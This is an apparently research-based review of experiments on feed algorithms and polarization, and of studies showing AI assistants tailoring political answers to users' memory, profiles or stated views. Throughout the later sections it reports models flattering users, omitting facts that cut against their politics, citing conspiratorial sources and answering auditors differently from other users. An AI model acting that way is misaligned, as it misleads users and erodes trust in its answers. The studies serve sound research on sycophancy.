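Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube so they could control its recommendations. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four studies, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage. In the first three, participants watched an opening video and then chose what to watch next, up to five videos in all. Half the participants, chosen at random, saw three recommendations after each video from the same side as that video and one from the other side. The rest saw two from each side. Sessions averaged 23 minutes, and participants answered questions roughly a week before the session and immediately after it.

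The slanted recommendations changed attitudes in only two cases, both in the third study. On a scale from 0 to 1, conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 to the right. In the fourth study, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or did not, and the increase made no difference.

The first three studies changed people's viewing less than their size suggests. Slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and the share of conservative videos among conservatives' choices by 12. Each person made at most four choices, so this was an increase of between a quarter and a half of one video. Liu and colleagues did show that their measures could detect persuasion, because moderates' attitudes shifted depending on the opening video's political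 side when slanted recommendations followed it. But they tested a mild slant in recommended videos, and people could still choose among them.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the tone of the feed instead. Their paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, appeared in *Science* in 2025 and reports an experiment on X during the 2024 election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed before it appeared on screen. A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of these counted as hostile. In one trial, with 727 participants, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed for half of them. In a parallel trial, with 529 participants,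 it added about 11 hostile posts a day to the feeds of half of them. Each trial lasted ten days, and the extension changed feeds only during the last seven.

On a feeling thermometer, participants shown fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and those shown more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect with about three years of change in American affective polarization, a comparison that sounds dramatic mainly because the trend is slow, at less than a degree a year. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals that nearly include zero, and the final survey came the day after the experiment ended. It is hard to attribute the result to participants guessing the study's purpose, since 74 per cent reported noticing no effect on their experience of X.

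X lets users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so outside researchers could assign people to either without the company's help. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this with 4,965 American users for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among the roughly one quarter who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize Republican issues such as inflation and crime. Among those who already used the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one had no detectable effect on political opinions. Neither switch changed affective polarization.

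The researchers traced this asymmetry to the accounts that users follow. X's algorithm promoted posts by political activists and showed 58 per cent fewer posts from news organizations than the chronological feed did. People new to the algorithm began following more conservative activists. Those who turned it off kept following the accounts they already followed, so they continued to see much of the same material. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that the surveys did not capture.

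The table compares the five experiments. A dash means the published results described above do not cover that outcome. The conversion of thermometer ratings uses an assumed standard deviation of about 20 degrees.

| Experiment | People and duration | What changed | Positions on issues | Feelings about the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues, Twitter | 1,239 people, one month | Opposing accounts added | Republicans 0.11 s.d. more conservative (2% of the scale), Democrats no clear change | – |
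| Nyhan and colleagues, Facebook | 23,377 people, three months | A third less like-minded content | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Liu and colleagues, copy of YouTube | 8,883 people, about 23 minutes | More slanted recommendations | Mostly no change, two shifts of 3% and 5% of the scale | No consistent change |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | 1,256 people, one week of changes | Hostile posts removed or added | – | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder (about 0.1 s.d.) |
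| Gauthier and colleagues, X | 4,965 people, seven weeks | Algorithm switched on or off | On: 0.12 s.d. more conservative. Off: no change | No measurable change |

### Do feeds polarize?

In experiments on X, changing the feed shifted opinions in one case and feelings in another. These findings contradict the general claim that feeds do not polarize, which people often draw from the Facebook and YouTube results.

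The two sets of results are easier to reconcile given what each experiment changed. The Facebook experiment changed whose posts people saw but reduced uncivil content only from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent of views, whereas Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 per cent. Politics also made up only about 7 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw, compared with about a third of the posts in Piccardi and colleagues' study of X. Treated Facebook users saw about 50 fewer like-minded posts a day, of which only three or four would have been political if the 7 per cent rate applied.

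Whether switching on X's algorithm increased polarization depends on how polarization is defined. Gauthier and colleagues report a shift to the right but no change in affective polarization. The shift seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. If so, ideological polarization between the parties increased, but the sample was too small to test this reliably. In the experiment by Bail and colleagues, nearly all the widening also came from one party.

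Duration alone can't explain the null results, which is a problem for the argument that feeds do polarize but the experiments were too short or too narrow to show it. One week was enough to change feelings on X, while three months of a different change on Facebook had no effect. The Facebook study was also large enough, according to Nyhan and colleagues, to detect an effect on affective polarization of about 0.02 standard deviations, a fraction of the effect that Piccardi and colleagues found.

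An experiment's length matters more for effects that build up. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), a researcher on the X study calls the effects small but points out that they emerged in seven weeks, whereas people have used algorithmic feeds for years. In the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, the researchers add that party identity may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. However, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations every seven weeks would add up to almost 0.9 in a year, which is implausibly large. The effect presumably levels off or fades, but none of these experiments shows when.

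The asymmetry on X shows a weakness in experiments that take something away from a feed. If an algorithm changes people partly by leading them to follow new accounts, removing it years later leaves those accounts in place, and the researchers will find no effect even if there was one. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot measure the effects of earlier Facebook use. For ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and they warn that an increase might raise polarization by more than a reduction lowers it.

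Experiments that removed the platform altogether have had mixed results. Allcott and colleagues' 2018 experiment reduced polarization on issues, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that a similar experiment before the 2020 election had no measurable effect on polarization. Removing only political advertisements from Facebook and Instagram in 2020 had no detectable effect on polarization, according to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*.

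All these experiments are also limited because they change the feeds of only a few thousand people. If ranking rewards hostile posts, politicians and activists may learn to write more of them, and those posts then reach the control group too. Comparing the two groups would miss that part of the effect.

There is also a dispute about what Facebook was doing during the 2020 studies. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gave some users a chronological feed over the same three months as the experiment on like-minded content. It found no significant effect on affective polarization. It also found that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9 per cent lower in the ordinary ranked feed than in the chronological one, which made Facebook's ranking look beneficial.

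Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking during the experiment, and that the paper on the experiment did not report them. Meta intended these changes to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by around 24 per cent in this period. The experiment may therefore have compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that showed less untrustworthy news than usual.

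Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That answers part of the objection, but readers could not have known that the ranking changed while the experiment was running. Bagchi and colleagues list problems with their own estimate, including that they define untrustworthy sources differently and that their dates do not exactly match the experiment's.

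The dispute matters less for the experiment on like-minded content. Both groups in that experiment had ranked feeds, so the emergency changes should have affected both, and the comparison between them is still fair. However, the results may reflect a period when Facebook was being most careful.

### From feeds to assistants

The distinction between exposure and effect applies equally to assistants. Audits of chatbots can show that two communities receive different answers, but not that the answers affect anyone. The experiments on X suggest looking at an answer's tone as well as its slant. An assistant that gives the club member only arguments against permits might not change the member's feelings towards the campaigners, but one that also mocks the campaigners might.

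The small effects of feeds are weaker evidence about assistants than about feeds. A slanted post is one of perhaps 250 that a Facebook user sees in a day, and the next may contradict it or have nothing to do with politics. When the club member asks an assistant about permits, the answer may be everything the member reads on the subject that day. The member also gets a single answer, whereas participants in the YouTube experiments had four videos to choose from. But someone who asks about politics twice a month has little exposure, however one-sided the answers are.

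A feed selects posts that other people wrote for a general audience, whereas an assistant writes for one reader and can answer each objection as it comes up. None of the feed experiments tested a system that can do this. In this respect, an assistant resembles the like-minded discussions in England. Their effect on affective polarization was about twice that of a week of altered feeds on X, though Hobolt and colleagues measured it immediately after the discussions.

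Privacy also removes a chance for other people to correct misleading claims. On X, an opponent can reply under a misleading post, and the reader may see the reply. Nobody else sees the assistant's answer to the club member unless the member shares it.

A feed that rewards hostility gives thousands of people a reason to write hostile posts. An assistant is less likely to have this effect because it writes its own answers rather than distributing other people's posts.

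## How assistants come to answer different communities differently

An assistant can adapt an answer to a user's community only if the model has some information about that community. Fine-tuning builds this information into the model, and standing instructions add it to every conversation. Memory is less direct, and Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, divides it into four steps: storing records about the user, selecting some of them for a given question, turning these into text, and giving the text to the model. A user's campaign work on gun laws, for example, could be lost at any step. The assistant may never have saved it, may not retrieve it for a question about tariffs, or may shorten it to "volunteers locally" before the model reads it.

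OpenAI's ChatGPT builds such a memory automatically. Even when the user switches it off, models can often still access their full name, general location and usage data, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026).

A model can also infer a user's politics from ordinary conversation. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested six AI systems with scripted users who discussed abortion without naming a party. When the users then asked each system to place them on a scale from conservative to liberal, all six put them in the right order.

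### The Princeton field audit

Most audits send questions to a model through a programming interface, with no real user and no memory. Researchers at Princeton University instead used people's own accounts. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the US midterm elections, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, five states with competitive Senate races. The researchers asked participants for their party, ideology and voting intention but did not pass this information on to ChatGPT. Participants then installed a browser extension that sent political questions from their accounts and recorded the answers. The questions covered candidates' positions, the effects of the administration's tariffs, local election news, and whom to vote for given a particular concern, such as the cost of living.

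The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the partisan slant of every answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans). They received the four answers together in random order, with no indication of which ones drew on memory.

The repetition was necessary because ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so one answer with memory could differ from one without it by chance. Suppose the judges score the campaigner's two answers without memory at 0 and 1, and the two with memory at −1 and −2. The gaps between each answer with memory and each answer without it are 1, 2, 2 and 3, which average 2. But two answers from the same setting also differ by 1, and subtracting that ordinary variation leaves an effect of 1 point. If memory made no difference, the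 two kinds of gap would be equal on average over many questions, and the effect would be roughly zero.

In the actual data it left 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, counting changes in either direction. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. If the shift was the same size for both parties, memory put the answers that Democrats and Republicans received about a sixth of a point further apart.

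Individual answers sometimes changed much more. For a Michigan Democrat whose main concern was protecting democracy, turning memory on moved the rating from 0 to −3, and the answer recommended the Democratic candidate. For an Ohio Republican who cared most about prescription drug costs, it moved the rating from −1.5 to 0. This second answer became more balanced by moving towards the user's party, so such a shift doesn't always slant an answer in the user's favour.

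The judges found an outright endorsement in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. The differences they did find were small. Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, quotes their finding that answers with memory were 3 per cent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

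The researchers call all these results preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), which Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) published nine days after the original, repeats the figures and the warning. The sample was small and consisted of people willing to let researchers use their accounts. Because ChatGPT may have a user's name and location even with memory off, the audit measures the effect of memory, which could be smaller than the effect of all the information ChatGPT has about the user. The fixed questions also removed the cue of a user's own wording, since the club member and the campaigner would probably phrase a question about permits differently.

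### What changes when users state their politics

Researchers have more often simply told a model which side the user is on. Lazovich (2023) ran an early test in *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs*, giving ChatGPT-3.5 a user's political affiliation and then asking it factual questions about politicians and news organizations. Left-leaning users tended to get more positive statements about left-leaning figures and outlets, and right-leaning users about right-leaning ones. Some answers included or omitted particular facts depending on the affiliation. That model is long out of date, but its successors also respond to a user's political affiliation.

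Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put multiple-choice survey questions to six newer models and varied only how the person asking introduced themselves. On the 500 questions that most divide Americans by party, the models' default answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' in 70 to 77 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, the figure fell to between 14 and 43 per cent, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat raised it to between 85 and 93 per cent. Claiming to be a university researcher changed it very little, so the models were responding to the politics in the introduction.

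A survey question forces the model to choose an option, but an assistant in ordinary use can avoid taking sides. Timoneda's audit therefore measured whether a system took a position and, if so, which one. In 7,500 conversations, scripted users revealed their views over several messages, asked a direct question, and then pressed twice for a clear answer. Timoneda counted it as a refusal when an answer laid out both sides without endorsing either. The table shows the results for abortion, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

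| System | Answers that took a position | Average position, lowest to highest user group | Who received a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 4.82 to 8.40 | Nearly everyone, liberals slightly more often |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24% | 0.09 to 8.21 | Liberals more often |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22% | 6.65 to 8.35 | Liberals more often |
| Grok 4.3 | 15% | 0.07 to 4.05 | No clear difference |
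| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Mostly moderate | 35% of answers to strong conservatives, 3% of answers to others |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | – | Nobody |

Scoring refusals as neutral would make most of these systems look centrist. DeepSeek declined about three quarters of the direct questions, but it had already responded to the users' earlier remarks. By the last remark, its replies scored an average of 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones. The positions in the table are less certain for systems that rarely took one. Only GPT's shift on abortion holds under the most pessimistic assumptions about the missing answers.

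How much the answers changed with the user depended on the topic as much as on the system. All six systems matched the user's taste on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they were able to adapt even though they held back on abortion. On climate change, four systems gave sceptics and believers nearly identical answers. Of their answers to sceptics, Gemma took no position in almost half, and Grok sided with the sceptics outright in about a quarter. All six condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathized with it.

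In those conversations, users expressed opinions, but a community-tuned assistant may know only that someone belongs to a group. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated these two kinds of information in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They asked 13 models to comment on short news items and added a profile of an American political type, a first-person opinion, both or neither. Judges scored each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right). Even without a stated opinion, the profile shifted the comments of all 13 models towards that type's usual position.

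Models that responded strongly to profiles tended to respond weakly to stated opinions, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Comments by Kimi K2.5 differed by up to 15.8 points between right-wing and left-wing profiles, but moved slightly against users' stated opinions. Llama 3.3 70B showed a gap of 4.6 points for profiles and 10.3 for opinions. Giving a model both a profile and an opinion had less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

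Sometimes the profile outweighed what the user had said. When a user with the profile of a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi's comments moved 6.9 points to the right. Similarly, a club member who tells the assistant that permits seem sensible might still get the club's arguments against them. An assistant that does this could make a community more uniform.

Slant that comes from a profile is also harder to notice. The judges found that comments omitted one side's facts in 9 per cent of cases when the assistant had no information about the user, 20 per cent when it had a profile and 28 per cent when it had the user's opinion.

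Memory can also change which sources an answer cites. Hagar gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the 2026 midterms, each with the same ten search results, and varied a short memory about the user. If the memory said the user liked a particular publisher, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three citations. If it said the user was a Republican, citations shifted to the right by the equivalent of replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about one in five answers. When the memory described a user who distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about election integrity, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing a false or conspiratorial claim in 54 per cent of answers, up from 24 per cent. OpenAI's models never cited such articles.

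Tone towards the user can change as well. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalization, found that assistants with memory used more deferential and agreeable language, whatever the user's background. But it instructed the model to act as the user's friend, which probably encouraged this. The Princeton researchers looked at tone about each candidate, so they could have missed a change in tone towards the user.

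### Why ordinary memory has smaller effects

The studies use different scales, so the shifts in these experiments can't be compared directly with the 0.10 standard deviations in the Princeton audit, though they look much larger. Törnberg and Schimmel count how often a model's answer moves from one party's side to the other, so a small move across the dividing line counts as much as a large one. Their multiple-choice format also leaves no room for a partial change, whereas ChatGPT can discuss both candidates and give one an extra sentence.

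A user who declares a party just before asking a question also gives the model an obvious cue. A real user's memory may consist mostly of recipes, work projects and travel plans, with only faint hints about politics. Hagar tested two such hints by telling the models that the user was a college professor or a real estate broker, occupations that lean strongly Democratic and Republican, respectively, in the United States. Neither significantly changed the balance of sources. An assistant can therefore have information that correlates with a user's politics without changing its answers much.

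Hagar's Republican memory combined an explicit label with an open-ended question, and its effect was clear but modest. This suggests that the form of the question and how explicit the cue was each explain part of the difference between the studies. Commercial products also add instructions and tools that are absent when researchers query a model directly.

The shooting club's instructions state which community the assistant serves, so experiments with explicit cues are a better guide than the Princeton audit to what the club member will read. The audit is closer to the campaigner's case, because its participants also used commercial products that had picked up information about them over time. But a year of conversations about gun-law campaigning is a much stronger cue than most of those participants probably gave, so the audit's average effect may understate how far the campaigner's answers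 have moved.

### Whether both sides get the same treatment

In Törnberg and Schimmel's study, models accommodated conservatives far more than progressives. The rightward shift was 8 times the leftward one when they measured how closely the models' answers matched the distribution of each party's answers, and several times as large when they counted the questions on which the models sided with each party.

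They attribute this mainly to the models' starting point. Default answers already lean left, so they have little room to move further left for a progressive user. Models that leaned further left by default moved further right for conservatives and less far left for progressives. This evidence is limited to six models, but it fits poorly with the idea that training makes models resist conservative users in particular. Hagar found the same asymmetry in cited sources, which also leaned left by default. When the assistant's memory recorded that the user was a Democrat, the sources shifted left less than a third as far as they shifted right for a Republican, and the leftward shift could have been due to chance.

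The default answer may be an adaptation to an assumed user. Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which option the person asking wanted to hear. The models chose the Democratic option 75 per cent of the time when the person gave no introduction, 87 per cent when the person claimed to be progressive and 19 per cent when the person claimed to be conservative. When asked to describe the likely asker, they nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's self-reports may not reflect how it produces its answers. If these self-reports are accurate, though, audits of untuned assistants have partly measured how models answer auditors in particular.

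Whether an assistant treats liberals and conservatives equally also depends on the reference point. Timoneda concludes that GPT accommodated liberals on abortion but gave strong conservatives only a compromise, which is right relative to the middle of the scale. But GPT's default position was 6.79, and from there its answers moved 1.6 points for the most liberal users and 2.0 for the most conservative, which is close to equal treatment. Grok's asymmetry was clearer and more recent. When Grok 3 answered, it took positions close to those of both liberals and conservatives. Grok 4.3, tested five months later, still did so for conservatives but gave liberals answers slightly below the midpoint.

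Whether an assistant adapts equally to Republicans and Democrats matters for fairness, but the gap between them can grow even if only the answers Republicans get change, because the two groups then read different things. Many default answers lean left, so this gap may appear even as the answers Republicans get become more balanced.

### Assistants built for one community

A community that writes standing instructions for its assistant can use them to give the assistant an identity, as well as to describe the user's. Fu and colleagues assigned five models left-wing, centrist or right-wing personas. The persona changed where a model's comments started on the political scale, but hardly affected how far information about the user then moved them. If a community's assistant works the same way, it will start from the community's position and still adapt to each member.

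EBanks and Jain (2026), in *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government*, describe CommunityLM, an early example of training on a community's own writing. Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues built it in 2022. They counted Twitter users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. They then fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, an early language model, on 4.7 million tweets from the Democrats and another on the same number from the Republicans.

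Each model completed sentences about 30 public figures and social groups, and the completions were scored for how favourable they were. Compared with a 2020 national survey, the models correctly predicted which party's supporters viewed a figure or group more favourably about 97 per cent of the time. However, the task was fairly easy, since a method based on keyword searches scored 93 on a closely related measure, where CommunityLM scored 97. Predicting which party likes a politician more is also much easier than reproducing how strongly its members feel or how much they disagree with one another.

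CommunityLM was a research tool that completed sentences rather than answering questions as an assistant does. But it shows that training on a community's ordinary posts is enough to make a model reproduce that community's likes and dislikes, without any instruction to take a side. The Republican version was also more negative overall, so the models picked up differences in tone as well as opinion.

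The training text determines which members of a community the model resembles. CommunityLM left out everyone who followed politicians from both parties, and people who tweeted more probably supplied more of its training data. An assistant trained on the club's online forum could likewise learn the views of its most active and committed members and present them as everyone's. Unlike a memory, those views would reach every user, and users could not turn them off in the settings.

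### How a model represents partisanship

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) examined the internal workings of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whereas audits compare a model's inputs with its outputs. The model passes text through 32 layers, and each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers. Tam collected these numbers for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and trained a simple classifier at each layer to predict the author's party from them. Classifiers at the earliest layers did little better than chance, but from about layer 14 onwards accuracy was high and stable.

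Tam found a single direction at layer 18, which is a weighted sum of that layer's numbers, that separated the parties' tweets well. A randomly chosen Republican tweet scored higher on it than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 94 per cent of the time. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right only 64 per cent of the time. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that the model holds more information about partisanship than its direct answers show.

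Tam then altered the numbers along this direction while the model was completing sentences. For a sentence about raising the minimum wage to $15, a push to the left produced text citing an Economic Policy Institute study that showed higher earnings for 41 million workers. A push to the right produced text citing a study by the libertarian Cato Institute that showed a cost of $1,200 a year for the average family. In some completions, position, tone and sources changed together. The model also credited real politicians with statements for which Tam could find no source. Removing the direction did not reliably produce neutral text. For example, the model still described Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance, as a step back for patient care.

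Tam concludes that such models encode information about their users this way, but the experiment does not establish this. The classifier learned from politicians' tweets rather than conversations with users, and Tam changed the model's internal numbers directly. A closer test would check whether a remark like the campaigner's shifts those numbers in the same direction, and whether blocking that shift restores the default answer.

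A Brazilian study of 21 models also gives reason to doubt that a clear internal direction makes a model adapt strongly to its users. Llama 3.1 8B's answers changed the least with the user's politics.

### Evidence from outside American party politics

*Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) reports on that study, by researchers at the State University of Campinas. They compared each model's answers to left-wing users, right-wing users and users whose politics it did not know. All 21 models moved towards the user's side, but by very different amounts, which model size alone did not explain. The gap between answers to left-wing and right-wing users was wider on public safety and the economy than on corruption, justice and democratic institutions. The researchers found that the answers left out facts and opinions that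 conflicted with the user's view, but did not find the answers factually wrong.

Bleick, Feldhus and colleagues gave chatbots biographies of German voters and politicians and found that the answers became sycophantic (*German Voter Personas Can Radicalize LLM Chatbots via the Echo Chamber Effect*). Biographies linked to the far-right Alternative für Deutschland had a stronger influence than others.

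Catalan independence divides people partly by national identity, and Timoneda's results on it differed from those on abortion. DeepSeek had mostly avoided taking a position on abortion, but on independence it sided with most users. Regardless of the user's view, Claude refused to take a position in 96 per cent of its answers, and Grok leaned towards keeping Catalonia in Spain. How a system treats political parties is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat national communities.

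An assistant can answer national communities differently based on language alone. Timoneda cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused to answer 90 per cent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but 19 per cent in English. Answers also vary with the country that produces the model. According to PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, Western models tended to portray figures associated with liberal values more favourably, while Chinese models favoured figures associated with state stability and were more critical of Chinese dissidents. If people mostly use models from their own country, those in different countries may get different accounts of the same person, even without personalization.

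There is much less evidence about religion and ethnicity. One of Fu and colleagues' profiles, "Faith and Flag Conservatives", describes a mostly white, older and Republican-leaning group, so it mixes ethnicity, age and party. It was the most right-wing of the nine profiles, yet six of the 13 models moved less far right for it than for "Committed Conservatives". Those models seemed to write about the group from outside instead of adopting its point of view. An assistant might do the same with a strongly religious user, but testing this would require an experiment that varied religion and held politics constant.

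## How an affirming assistant changes one person's views

Tailored answers can push groups apart only if they change what readers think. In theory, they could do this even to a careful reader who sees no false statements. Results from experiments with real users conflict. The experiment that covered the widest range of decisions found that flattering advice drew people with opposite leanings closer together.

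### Updating on selected evidence

Suppose the campaigner thinks it 60 per cent likely that permit laws reduce gun deaths, and the club member thinks it 40 per cent likely. Both revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence. It is easiest to apply to odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The campaigner starts at 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 and the club member at 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67. If people are 1.5 times as likely to come across an argument for the claim when the claim is true as when it is false, the argument multiplies these odds by 1.5. An equally strong argument against the claim divides them by 1.5.

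Each neighbour now hears three arguments for their own side. The campaigner's odds rise to 1.5 × 1.5³, or about 5.06, a probability of about 84 per cent. The club member's odds fall to 0.67 ÷ 1.5³, or about 0.20, a probability of about 16 per cent. If both had heard the same three arguments for the claim, they would have ended near 84 and 69 per cent, and the gap between them would have shrunk.

The neighbours mistakenly treat the arguments as a fair sample, when the assistant chose them to suit each reader. A user who knows this should give each argument less weight, and how much less depends on how many arguments the assistant had to choose from. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models an assistant that looks up two facts before each reply. Each fact points towards the truth with probability 3/5, so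 a fact picked at random changes the odds by a factor of (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5, as in the example.

Now suppose the assistant has two facts to choose from and passes on one that suits the user whenever it can. It will have such a fact 84 per cent of the time if the user is right and 64 per cent of the time if the user is wrong. A welcome fact should multiply the odds that the user is right by only 0.84 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.31. With ten facts to choose from, the assistant would almost always find a welcome one, and the factor would drop to 1.006. An unwelcome fact from this assistant is unusually strong evidence. If it had two facts to choose from, both must have been unwelcome, and the user should divide the odds by 2.25.

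| What the neighbours hear | How they treat it | Campaigner | Club member | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 60.0% | 40.0% | 20.0 |
| Three arguments each for their own side | As a fair sample | 83.5% | 16.5% | 67.0 |
| Three arguments each for their own side | As the better of two facts each time | 77.2% | 22.8% | 54.5 |
| Three arguments each for their own side | As the best of ten facts each time | 60.4% | 39.6% | 20.9 |
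| The same three arguments for the claim | As a fair sample | 83.5% | 69.2% | 14.3 |

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove a related result about users who don't discount the chatbot's replies at all. In their model, a user picks a hypothesis with a probability equal to their belief in it and tells a chatbot. The chatbot replies with an example that would be typical if the hypothesis were true, and the user treats the example as independent evidence. Averaged over all the hypotheses the user might have picked, these examples are exactly the mix the user already expected, so on average they don't shift the user's beliefs. But someone who keeps naming the same hypothesis keeps receiving support for it and becomes steadily more certain. Similarly, the neighbours' average belief stays at 50 per cent while they become surer of opposite things,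 so a survey that tracked only the average would miss the change.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot their guess, received another sequence, and revised the guess. If someone guessed "increases by 2", a confirming chatbot might show 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the true rule. Only 5.9 per cent of participants found the rule when OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose the sequences without instructions about which to show, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who saw sequences of even numbers drawn at random.

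Participants' confidence in their guess rose by 5.4 points out of 100 with the ordinary chatbot and fell by 56.8 with the random sequences. Around nine tenths of the difference thus came from the ordinary chatbot not lowering confidence as the random sequences did, and only a tenth from it raising confidence. Flattery alone did not seem to be the problem, since 11.8 per cent found the rule with a chatbot that was told to praise them but was given no instructions about which sequences to show. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the task was abstract and the stakes low. They think the effect could be weaker in politics, because people start with firmer beliefs, or stronger, because developers train models to avoid giving offence on political topics.

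Knowing that an assistant flatters its users protects them only partly. Chandra and colleagues simulated users who started undecided and talked to a chatbot for up to 100 rounds. When the chatbot always gave the reply that best confirmed the user's latest opinion, true or not, half the simulated users became at least 99 per cent sure of something false. Limiting the chatbot to facts made this outcome rarer, as did making users aware that it might be sycophantic, but neither eliminated it. Aware users have to work out both what is true and how much the chatbot is flattering them from the same messages, and they can get both wrong.

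### Political attitudes

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested affirming chatbots on political questions in three experiments with 3,285 Americans. In the first, 1,083 people used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, one told to validate their views, or one told to question them. A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, repeated this with GPT-5 on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

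Conversations with the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and more certain by 4.04 (Iyer, 2025, *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*). These shifts are small, but they came from a single short conversation. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*). If extremity means distance from the midpoint of the scale, and both sides moved equally, the gap between people on opposite sides would have widened by a little over 5 points.

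The evidence on chatbots that challenge their users is less clear. Rathje and colleagues report that these chatbots reduced extremity and certainty, and Iyer puts the fall in extremity at 2.28 points relative to the control group. But Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) summarize the same work more cautiously in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They write that chatbots explicitly instructed to flatter or challenge sometimes shifted attitudes, and that standard models had no effect. Iyer likewise notes that GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

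The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, separated the effects of facts and validation. Some chatbots gave facts to support their agreement or disagreement with the user, and others gave none. Among the chatbots that gave facts, the validating ones left people with more extreme attitudes than the challenging ones did. Among those that gave none, there was no difference. Validation instead determined how much people enjoyed the conversation. The results on attitudes fit the neighbours' example, in which selected arguments alone change people's views. However, the comparison between validating and challenging chatbots doesn't show how much of the difference came from welcome facts hardening attitudes and how much from unwelcome facts softening them.

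Participants do not seem to have noticed the selection. They rated the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. Afterward, they also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. If the club member trusts an affirming assistant in the same way, the second row of the table is a better guide to the result than the fourth.

### Personal disputes

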